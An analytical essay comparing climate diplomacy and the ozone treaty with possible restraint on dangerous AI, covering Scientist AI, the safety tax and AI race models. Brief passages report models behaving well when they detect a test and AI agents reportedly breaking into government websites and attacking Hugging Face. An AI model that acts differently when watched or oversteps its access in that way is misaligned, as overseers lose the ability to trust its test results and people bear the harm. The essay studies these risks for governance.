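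Then the cost of the solar alternative drops to $70. The exporter must lower its coal price to $70 to keep its customer, so its profit halves. The agreement would now cost the importer nothing, while the exporter would still lose $1.5 billion.

| Cost of solar per tonne of coal replaced | Yearly cost of the agreement to the importer | To the exporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion |
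| $70 | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $40 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The total cost of restraint has fallen by two thirds, which should make a deal easier. But the fossil fuel exporter bears all of the remaining cost, and it can block a deal at a UN climate conference.

The exporter also has more reason to oppose an agreement than before. When an agreement would have been expensive for importers, the exporter could rely on them to resist it. If the exporter thinks the chance of an agreement has risen from 5% to 50%, its expected loss has risen from $150 million to $750 million a year, even though its mines are worth half as much. Once solar costs only $40, the exporter has no profit left to defend. Opposition should therefore grow as the substitute becomes competitive and fade once it has eliminated the exporter's profit.

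In this example, the importer could buy the exporter's consent. It spends $1.5 billion a year less on energy than when coal cost $100, exactly what the exporter stands to lose. Real governments have been unwilling to pay. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park in the ground if others gave it $3.6 billion, about half what it expected to earn. By 2013, it had received about $13 million and abandoned the offer.

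Saudi Arabia's behaviour fits the theory well. In Antalya it promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories, so customers could keep buying fossil fuels under a strict climate policy. Saudi Arabia also burns oil in its own power stations, and it can sell abroad any oil that solar power replaces there. A fossil fuel exporter can therefore welcome a renewables goal while resisting any limit on what it sells.

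Other countries' positions matched their fuel trade less closely. Norway is one of the world's largest gas exporters and Colombia exports coal and oil, yet both wanted stronger language on fossil fuels. Omni's *Försvarare av avtal besvikna* lists China and Pakistan with Saudi Arabia among the countries that defended the final draft, even though Pakistan imports much of its fuel and its people had just bought a very large number of solar panels.

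Depending on fossil fuels may matter more than owning them. Norway has saved about $2 trillion of its oil and gas income and could manage without new fields. China and India import most of their oil but mine most of their own coal, and whole regions depend on those mines for jobs and taxes. Dependence on fossil fuels doesn't explain the position of Pakistan, which has relied on Saudi loans and badly wanted an agreement on adaptation. The asset theory helps predict which states will lead the opposition, but not where every state will stand.

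The political scientist Matthew Paterson doubts that owners of vulnerable assets can ever counterbalance the fossil fuel industry. He argues that they have had little influence so far, and that by the time the danger feels existential to them, it will be too late to prevent. He would replace them in the theory with owners of "climate-saving assets", such as wind farms and efficient buildings, who earn more as the transition proceeds.

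The Antalya talks offer some support for his first point, since the small island states objected strongly throughout and got neither the wording nor the money they wanted. His hope for the owners of clean assets looks less well founded. China has most of the world's solar factories but did not press for a promise to leave fossil fuels, which it does not need in order to sell panels. During the conference it signed a renewable energy memorandum with Türkiye worth about $15 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

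### Do producers sell sooner?

Producers can also react in the market. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a "green paradox" in which climate policy speeds up warming because owners of fossil fuels, expecting demand to fall, sell more now.

Suppose the owner of an oil field can earn $50 on a barrel today and 5% a year on money in the bank. Waiting ten years makes sense only if she will then earn at least $81 on the barrel. If she expects to earn $90, she leaves the oil in the ground. If cheap electric cars lower that expectation to $60, she sells today. When many owners do this, the current price drops and people burn more oil.

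Maya Norman and Wolfram Schlenker found the effect in oil prices. They reported in 2024 that oil futures fell on days when betting-market odds of the American climate bill of 2009–10 passing rose. They estimated that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%.

The evidence that producers cause more pollution this way is weaker. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf studied the American acid rain programme, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell in between, as the theory predicts. Power plants may have burned somewhat more coal overall, but the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most reason to hurry.

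Producers who expect lower demand also have less reason to invest in new wells, which works against the paradox. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that climate policies reduced investment by oil and gas companies by about 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. Abu Dhabi's national oil company has since moved the target date for its capacity expansion up from 2030 to 2027, but in 2024 Saudi Arabia cancelled a planned expansion.

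All this research concerns climate policy, and a cheap substitute may have a different effect. A policy that takes effect in ten years gives fossil fuel producers time to sell first, but solar panels and electric cars are already taking their customers. If these become cheap enough, some oil and coal will never be worth extracting. The green paradox is therefore a reason to expect smaller early cuts in emissions, but there is little evidence that it cancels the benefit.

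### New disputes over trade and money

Cheap clean technology has also caused disputes, mainly because so much of it comes from China. In 2024 the United States raised its tariffs to 100% on Chinese electric cars and 50% on Chinese solar cells. The EU added duties of up to 35.3% on Chinese electric cars the same year, and India had put a 40% duty on imported solar panels in 2022. All three accepted more expensive emission cuts in the hope of protecting or building their own industries.

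The EU's carbon border charge has caused a different dispute. It has applied to imports since January 2026 and will rise in steps until 2034. Making a tonne of steel with coal releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at a carbon price of €75 a tonne, the full charge would be about €150, or a quarter of a typical steel price. India calls the charge a non-tariff barrier, according to *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025). Cheap solar panels don't help Indian steel companies much, because most of their emissions come from the coal in the furnace.

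Developing countries raised the issue at the climate talks. At COP30 they won a decision to hold four events on trade in 2027 and 2028, and a statement that climate measures should not be disguised restrictions on trade. In Antalya, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Ayoub complained that the final text left out border charges and finance. An oil producer that wanted to avoid discussing oil could thus share a grievance with countries that had no oil industry to protect.

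Falling solar prices have also done little to settle who pays for climate action in poor countries. Those countries still borrow at high interest rates, and cheaper panels don't reduce the cost of sea walls. Developing countries wanted $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. That figure disappeared from the drafts, leaving a promise to "at least triple" adaptation finance with no stated baseline. Tripling $40 billion would give $120 billion, but tripling the roughly $26 billion that rich countries and development banks provided in 2023 would give only about $78 billion.

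Before most delegates arrived, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, declared talks on new finance "dead in the water". The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, raised about $50 million at the conference, a sixth of its annual target. Hoekstra later denied that finance had caused the failure, and the EU pointed out that it had provided €32.3 billion in public climate finance in 2025, according to Report's *EU didn't endorse outcomes of COP31, faces criticism regarding climate finance* (2026). Still, a government that offers no new money is in a weak position to ask poorer countries to give up coal.

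### Where substitutes are still expensive

Cheap solar power and batteries help with electricity, cars and heating. Steel, cement, aviation and farming together cause about a fifth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and clean versions of their products remain expensive or incomplete. These are rough figures from around 2025, before the Iran war pushed up fuel prices:

| Sector | Share of emissions | Main substitute | Extra cost |
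|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | About 7% of carbon dioxide | Iron made with clean hydrogen instead of coal | 20–40% |
| Cement | About 6% of carbon dioxide | Ordinary cement with carbon capture | 50–100% |
| Aviation | About 2.5% of carbon dioxide | Fuel from waste oils, plants or clean hydrogen | 100–400% |
| Farming | About 11% of all greenhouse gases | No full substitute; plant-based meat replaces some livestock | About 80% for plant-based meat in American shops |

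The extra cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide varies widely between sectors. If steel costs $600 a tonne, making it cleanly adds roughly $60 to $120 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Aviation costs more. Burning a tonne of jet fuel releases about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If that fuel costs $700 a tonne and a substitute that avoids 80% of its emissions costs $1,800, the airline pays more than $400 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids. Many governments now choose solar power for their own benefit, but few would choose this. Cuts in these sectors will depend much more on cooperation, or on taxpayers willing to pay for early plants as German electricity customers paid for early solar panels.

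Farming is difficult for another reason. Much of its pollution is methane from cattle and rice fields and nitrous oxide from fertiliser, so clean electricity cannot remove it. One feed additive cuts a dairy cow's methane by about 30%, but farmers gain nothing from using it unless somebody pays them.

Cement complicates the argument over carbon capture. More than half of the carbon dioxide from making cement comes from limestone, which releases the gas when heated, so a cement plant running on solar power would still emit it. A Norwegian cement plant at Brevik began capturing about half of its emissions in 2025, with the government paying most of the cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes carbon capture in its scenarios for limiting warming.

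Carbon capture is nonetheless a poor substitute for giving up coal and oil in general. AP reports that it captures much less than 1% of the world's emissions. Grist adds that nearly 90% of the projects companies and governments planned between 1972 and 2018 were never built, and that most of those built use the captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil. The Antalya draft called for capture on the scale of a billion tonnes a year by 2035, about twenty times today's capacity. Countries could support capture for cement without supporting it for oil, but the text that Saudi Arabia and the EU were arguing over covered both.

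### Did the rules or the times cause the failure?

Some participants blame the need for consensus. Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for UN climate conferences, so nearly 200 states must reach consensus on each decision. Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 countries wanted to restate the Dubai promise in Antalya. That is about two thirds of the Paris Agreement's members, which would have been just enough to pass a decision under one of the voting rules governments have considered.

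The consensus rule gave a minority the power to block decisions, but it does not explain why that minority used this power on fossil fuels. Governments made the promise in Dubai under the same rule. In Antalya they adopted 46 other decisions, by Daily Sabah's count, on subjects such as carbon markets and adaptation. They failed to adopt one on cutting emissions, to which Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to Down To Earth (2026).

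Voting might not have helped either. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, can decide by vote. In October 2025 its members voted 57–49 for a one-year delay to a plan to charge ships for their emissions. Saudi Arabia had proposed the delay, and the United States had threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions.

Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who chaired the negotiations, blamed the "most complicated and fraught geopolitical environment in living memory", according to Prothom Alo's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31*. The United States was absent, and the Iran war had made energy expensive. Russia argued that leaving fossil fuels too quickly could threaten affordability and security, according to IBTimes UK's *COP31 Climate Deal Fails*. High prices made that argument easier to defend and oil more profitable.

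Earlier conferences provide a rough check on whether war or American absence explains the stall. Governments made the Dubai promise in 2023 despite wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They failed to repeat it in 2024, when the United States still took part under Biden, so American absence can't be the whole reason. It may still have mattered, because the United States and China issued a joint statement supporting the renewables goal shortly before Dubai, and no country took on that role in 2025 or 2026.

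Geopolitics and the hosts' decisions better explain why Antalya produced no deal at all. The EU had accepted final texts that didn't mention fossil fuels in 2024 and 2025, but it refused to accept another in Antalya. Bloomberg notes that a cover decision is optional and that most of these conferences have ended without one, but that Türkiye and Australia had made one their main goal. With different hosts or a more patient EU, the conference might have ended in another weak agreement that didn't mention fossil fuels.

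In *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, Genovese argues that the costs of climate action fall mainly on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers. She also argues that consensus procedures have slowed the talks.

About 60 countries that want to leave fossil fuels met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 to discuss a phase-out, with no Saudi or Russian veto. Their next steps can show how much the consensus rule was holding them back. If it was the main obstacle, they are likely to set dates for ending their own production and use of fossil fuels. If they still hesitate, the obstacle is their own dependence on mines, oil fields and the revenue they bring.

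## What would a safe substitute for dangerous AI be, and what would it cost?

A safe substitute for dangerous AI would do the work that states and companies want from the most capable systems, without the risk of pursuing goals nobody gave it or helping someone build a weapon. Solar power was a simpler substitute, because a household needs the same thing from every kilowatt hour. People want many things from AI, including medical research, cheaper office work and military advantage. A safe system might replace a dangerous one for some of these purposes and be useless for others.

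### Narrow systems

One possible safe substitute is an AI system built for a single task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists have used it widely since 2021. It cannot browse the internet, write software or make plans, so it has little opportunity to escape human control. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how DeepMind has used AI in biology, materials science and mathematics. A government that mainly wants new medicines from AI could get much of what it needs from systems like AlphaFold.

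Narrow systems can't do general work, though, and many products that look narrow are built on general models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes a version of the company's most powerful model with a legal search index and extra instructions. This version earned full credit on 20.8% of a set of legal assignments, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary model. Most of the ability therefore came from the general model, and a country that gave up such models would lose the legal product too.

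A specialised model isn't necessarily safe either, because knowledge that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model, which the company tested for biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks.

### Scientist AI

Another candidate is a general system designed to be safe from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his co-authors proposed one called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would predict and explain but have no goals of its own. They suggested using it to speed up research, to check what other AI systems are about to do, and to help build more capable systems safely.

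*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI would work. Software would first rewrite the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". An ordinary language model trained on a forum post claiming that a vaccine causes an illness learns to write similar posts, whereas Scientist AI would learn that someone made the claim and estimate how likely it is to be true. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers, so it would have no incentive to manipulate people. Separate code would withhold any answer that the system itself judged too likely to cause harm.

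The safety argument rests on a formula:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems among all those that fit the training data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one system in a billion is dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous system is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

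The argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops goals of its own. It leaves out deliberate misuse, unintentional errors and the safety of agents built on the predictor. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, and the largest companies are trying to sell them. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that companies like OpenAI and Google want to create virtual employees. Bengio told the magazine that people can have AI's benefits without agents. That may be true of finding a cure for cancer, but a company that wants software to run its accounts department needs an agent.

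Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, the claim only compares more honest predictors with less honest ones, and customers may still lose something by giving up an agent for a predictor.

Nobody had built a full Scientist AI by late 2026. Bengio and colleagues state what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve but don't provide a completed algorithm for it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts LawZero's initial funding at $30 million. Canadian magazine Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, perhaps in Canadian dollars. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power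 to train and test the main components at scale. In CBS News' November interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals because dangerous systems were arriving sooner than he had expected.

Cost will matter even if the method works. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent, and that training it will take resources on the same scale as training today's leading models did. A company that had to train its own guard at that scale would roughly double its training bill, while five companies that split the cost of one would each pay about 20% more.

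### Frontier models made safer

Companies could also keep building frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time, and make them safe. This candidate comes closest to providing the same service, since it would be the same product with more training, testing and monitoring. It is also the only one in wide use. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and restrict access to the riskiest abilities.

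There is no good evidence that these models' precautions work. Bengio told CBS News that companies don't really know how to stop their systems from doing things that are bad for people. He also said that models behave well when they detect a test, which makes a good test result hard to interpret. A state that replaced dangerous AI with a model like this might not reduce the danger much.

Verification tools, such as data centre inspections or chips that record how developers use them, can't replace a dangerous AI system because they don't do the work people want from AI. But they could make an agreement cheaper to check. In the ten-state emissions game, expensive cuts needed a much higher chance of catching cheats than cheap ones did, so good verification can support an agreement while the substitute is still expensive.

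### Measuring the safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making an AI system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. As a ratio, it can take two forms:

tax in money or time = (safe − unsafe) ÷ unsafe, for systems of equal performance

tax in performance = (unsafe − safe) ÷ unsafe, for systems of equal cost

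If a safe model takes twelve months to develop and an equally capable unsafe one takes nine, the tax is 33% in time. If safety training lowers a model's score on a mathematics test from 80 to 76, the tax is 5% in performance. The two should be measured separately, because a company might readily accept the lower score but refuse to wait three months while a rival takes its customers.

Most published measurements concern performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Huang and others further trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey also reports Lin and others' finding that training a model on human feedback made it worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies they tested, merging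 models worked best.

Such losses may depend on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Zhang and others balanced safety and reasoning better by training on shorter chains of reasoning, while Chen and others protected the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model. Its method aims to make the model safer without reducing its general abilities, by selecting training examples of moderate difficulty and using rewards that software can check.

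Researchers can also intervene earlier, by adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI to the text from which models first learn language. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that doing this had a marginal effect on general capabilities, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are cheap and easy to add to their existing training. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and were far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

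*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares four larger, publicly available models (27 to 72 billion parameters) with altered copies that no longer refuse dangerous requests. The researchers made each copy by removing a single pattern from the model's internal calculations. The comparison measures what a model loses by refusing, but it may miss losses from other safety training, because the altered copies went through that training too.

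These studies use different models, tests and definitions of safety, so averaging their results would mean little. The survey's definition describes the loss of performance as inevitable, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that researchers shouldn't assume this. In 2021 Anthropic researchers found that simple measures to make their language models more helpful and honest did not harm the larger models' performance.

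None of these studies measures the safety tax on a whole frontier system. To do that, a company would have to build its best model both with and without precautions and compare all the costs, including staff, monitoring, outside testing, delay and lost sales. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused the testing and release of models that didn't meet safety standards. A fall in test scores would not capture the cost of those pauses. IRENA has collected the costs of solar projects since 2010, but there is no comparable record for AI, so nobody can yet say whether its safety tax is falling.

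A low tax might not be enough to win political support either. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that lost usefulness is only one predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, and perhaps not the main one. Similarly, officials in Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico hardly considered the recent fall in solar prices when they wrote their climate pledges.

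### When a system's worth depends on rivals

A solar farm in Spain produces just as much electricity if Morocco burns coal, but an AI system that defends a bank against hackers is worth less if the hackers get a better one. Prestige also depends on how one compares with rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Barnhart on the role prestige played in the space race and might play between the United States and China.

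Suppose two states each choose between a dangerous AI system worth 100 and a safe one worth 90. Each dangerous system imposes an expected loss of 15 on each state, because it might cause a disaster. If a system's value depends only on its own abilities, a state that switches from the safe system to the dangerous one gains 10 and loses 15, so both states choose the safe system without any agreement.

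Now suppose that every point by which a state's system beats its rival's is worth another 3. Switching to the dangerous system gains a state 10 directly and 30 from the change in relative position, far more than the 15 it loses. Both states switch, so neither ends up ahead. Each bears the losses from both dangerous systems and ends up with 70 instead of 90.

A state would choose a safe system on its own if the system were worth more than 85 in the first case, or more than 96.25 in the second. This threshold corresponds to the cost below which states cut emissions without a treaty, and rivalry makes it much harder to reach. Safe systems may therefore be good enough for hospitals to use long before they are good enough for armies.

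Energy involves some rivalry. Cheap coal power can help a steel company undercut its competitors, which is why Sweden reduced its carbon tax for manufacturers. And some uses of AI are valuable even if they don't beat a rival's. A vaccine designed with AI works just as well if another country has a better one. The comparison with solar power is therefore closest for medicine and science, and weakest for weapons, hacking and markets where the best product takes most of the sales.

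Governments may also exaggerate how much a lead is worth. Advocates of racing claim that slowing down for safety checks would leave their country vulnerable, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a nation more secure. In the example, both states would choose the safe system only if each point of lead were worth less than half a point, instead of 3. Diplomacy or better intelligence about a rival might change that value, but a cheaper safe system would not.

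### A moving target

Solar engineers also had a fixed target, because coal power provided the same service in 2025 as in 2010. They only had to keep lowering their costs. AI systems keep improving, so a safe system designed to match today's best may be far behind the newest ones by the time it is ready.

One measure of progress is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles at a steady rate, a system that lags behind can handle this share of the leading system's task length:

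share = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the length of task that AI systems can do doubles every four months, and the safe system is six months behind the leading one. The safe system can then do tasks 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, as long as those the leading system can do. When the leading system can do a 16-hour task, the safe one can do a task of between five and six hours. A year later the figures would be 128 and 45 hours.

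METR, a research group that runs such tests, estimated in January 2026 that task length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Several later estimates were closer to four months. If task length doubles every three months, the share falls to 25%. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the share is 55%. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so nobody knows whether the newest systems have kept to the trend. The six-month lag is also an assumption, because no finished Scientist AI exists to test.

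A lag matters less where a customer needs only a certain level of ability. Once a safe system can translate letters well, a more capable rival won't take much of that work from it. A lag also disappears if the leaders stop for long enough while the safe system's developers keep working. In the example, a six-month halt would be enough.

### What happens in a race

Unsafe systems are quicker to build, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and a race would also draw money and time away from safety research. Economists and political scientists have modeled how much safety rivals would give up.

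*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

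The outcome depends on how much ability varies. If it varies widely, a team gains little by skimping on safety, so a wide range acts like a low safety tax. When teams know nobody's ability, including their own, each chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = range of ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

With two teams, full enmity and a range of 0.5, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. At a range of 1.5 the chance falls to 25%, and at 2 it is zero. A lower safety tax therefore always helps in this model. These are the chances of disaster at a range of 1.5, worked out from the formulas in the paper:

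| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Reducing the enmity between teams, or the number of teams, helps in all of these cases. Knowing each other's progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take risks. This could be a problem for verification, since inspectors may reveal who is winning.

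Later models give less cause for pessimism about information. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that making abilities public usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

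### When safer technology increases the danger

In Armstrong's model a team chooses how many precautions to take with one kind of system. A state may also choose between a cautious system and a more powerful one, or wait until it understands the technology better. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied this choice in a working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They found that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technology, making it safer may reduce the total risk less than expected, or even increase it, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. This effect is called risk compensation.

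A simple game with two rival states shows how this can happen. A cautious system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a powerful one has a 20% chance. A powerful system beats a cautious one nine times in ten, and two systems of the same kind are equally likely to win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 100, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 40. For simplicity, the total risk of disaster is the sum of the two systems' risks.

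If both states choose the cautious system, each expects to lose 2 from disasters and 20 from the race, 22 in total. A state that switched to the powerful system would expect to lose 21 from disasters and 4 from the race, 25 in total. So neither switches, and the chance of disaster is 2%.

Then researchers halve the risk from the powerful system to 10%. Each state now expects to lose only 15 if it switches, so both switch. The chance of disaster rises to 20%, and each state expects to lose 40, so the safety research has made both of them worse off.

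The result changes with the cost of losing the race:

| Cost of losing the race | Chance of disaster before the research | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 40 | 2% | 20% |
| 80 | 40% | 20% |

When the penalty for losing is small, the powerful system is still too risky for either state to use. When the penalty is 80, both states were already using it, so making it safer lowers the total risk. The research raises the total risk only in the middle case, where the states had been holding back and the improvement is big enough to make them switch. Even then, it does so only if the powerful system remains more dangerous than the cautious one. If the research had cut the powerful system's risk to below 1%, both states would have switched and the total risk would still have fallen.

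It is uncertain how common the middle case is. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model, by Trager and others, in which companies can choose any level of performance instead of just two. In this model, risk compensation can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But the total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. If companies are pushing performance as far as they can, safety improvements always reduce the risk. Safety research therefore reduces risk more reliably when developers are reckless than when they are fairly careful.

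Improving the cautious system, by contrast, makes states less likely to switch to the powerful one. Suppose researchers in the two-state game have halved the powerful system's risk to 10%, but have also improved the cautious system so that it loses only six times in ten. A state now expects to lose 27 if it switches to the powerful system and 22 if it stays with the cautious one, so both states stay and the chance of disaster remains 2%. Solar power is like the improved cautious system, because it makes coal less attractive. Safety measures for frontier models are more like carbon capture, which gives a coal company a reason to keep operating.

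A state's position in the race also matters. Stafford and colleagues found that when rivals are hostile, a state slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe system, and become more careful if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a simple game, though, and a government with advisers and voters may act differently. If real states behave this way, a state that adopts a safe substitute and falls six months behind could find that choice hard to defend, and provoking that state could be dangerous for its rivals.

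Subsidies can backfire too. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The safety tax is high if better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. With one set of parameter values, doubling spending on both lowers a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to 74%. Cheaper computing power can therefore make a race more dangerous. Solar had no similar problem, because cheaper silicon only made panels easier to sell.

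In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer solves the problem, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can be careful. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. German customers pushed the price of solar panels down a little whether they bought a few or millions, but a government that supports a safe AI developer may have to spend enough to put it clearly ahead. Even then, the result depends on the assumption that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance.

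## Must AI restraint wait until safe alternatives are cheap?

The history of solar power suggests an argument for putting off any serious attempt to restrain AI:

1. States accept deep restraint only when it costs them little.
2. Cheap substitutes are what lower that cost.
3. Safe AI is not yet a cheap substitute for dangerous AI.
4. So states will not accept deep restraint on dangerous AI until safe AI is cheap.

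This conclusion is a prediction, and it supports waiting only if limits do nothing to make substitutes cheaper. That was roughly true of solar power, because climate treaties explain little of the fall in its costs. The ozone treaty is a better test, because governments agreed to restrict CFCs while the replacements for many uses were still expensive.

### What makes restraint worth its cost

Climate politics supports the claim that states avoid expensive restraint. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol rather than pay to meet its target, and it is hard to name a large state that made very expensive emissions cuts mainly because a treaty required them.

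But how much a state will pay for a safe system also depends on the losses it expects to avoid. In the earlier game between two rival states, a state that switched to the dangerous AI system gained 40 and lost an expected 15 to disasters. If governments learned that the expected loss was really 45, both would keep the safe system, even though it had become no cheaper and no better. Evidence of danger can therefore have the same effect as a cheaper substitute, provided that governments believe it.

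The claim that safe AI isn't yet a cheap substitute is strongest for armies and others who must match their rivals, and weaker for ordinary work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people but leave today's applications in use. Today's models would then be the substitute, and companies already sell them cheaply. A state that joined would give up only future gains. But today's models aren't clearly safe. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that AI agents from the leading companies have broken into government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

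### The ozone treaty came before the cheap substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs might be destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light. Its loss would cause more skin cancer and eye disease. According to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries then banned CFCs in spray cans, which pump sprays and roll-on deodorants could replace at no extra cost, but not in refrigerators, foams or the solvents that cleaned microchips.

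Chemists had known about the most promising replacements for those uses for decades, but nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Some manufacturers began research in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they estimated that the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming. Up to this point, the history strongly supports the argument for waiting.

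DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits before the Montreal Protocol was signed, but committed to stop making CFCs only afterwards. In September 1986 it came out in favour of limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Governments signed the protocol a year later. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling US senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

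The modest 1987 treaty froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Dugoua calculates that world CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

The protocol also made staying out expensive. From 1990, members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained them. They also threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, such as some electronics, but eventually decided this was impractical. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven states, with two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked acting almost alone. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), staying out became truly costly in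 the early 1990s, when members made up enough of the world economy.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the protocol, which they did in 1991 and 1992. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (Stimson Center, 2024) credits the protocol's mix of incentives and penalties and recommends that governments learn from it when dealing with cyberattacks.

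No state has ever left the Montreal Protocol, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies exit clauses with a possible AI treaty in mind. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, but the two treaties have very similar withdrawal terms, so those terms can't explain the difference. The protocol's trade measures may explain part of it, and so may the fact that CFC substitutes soon became affordable.

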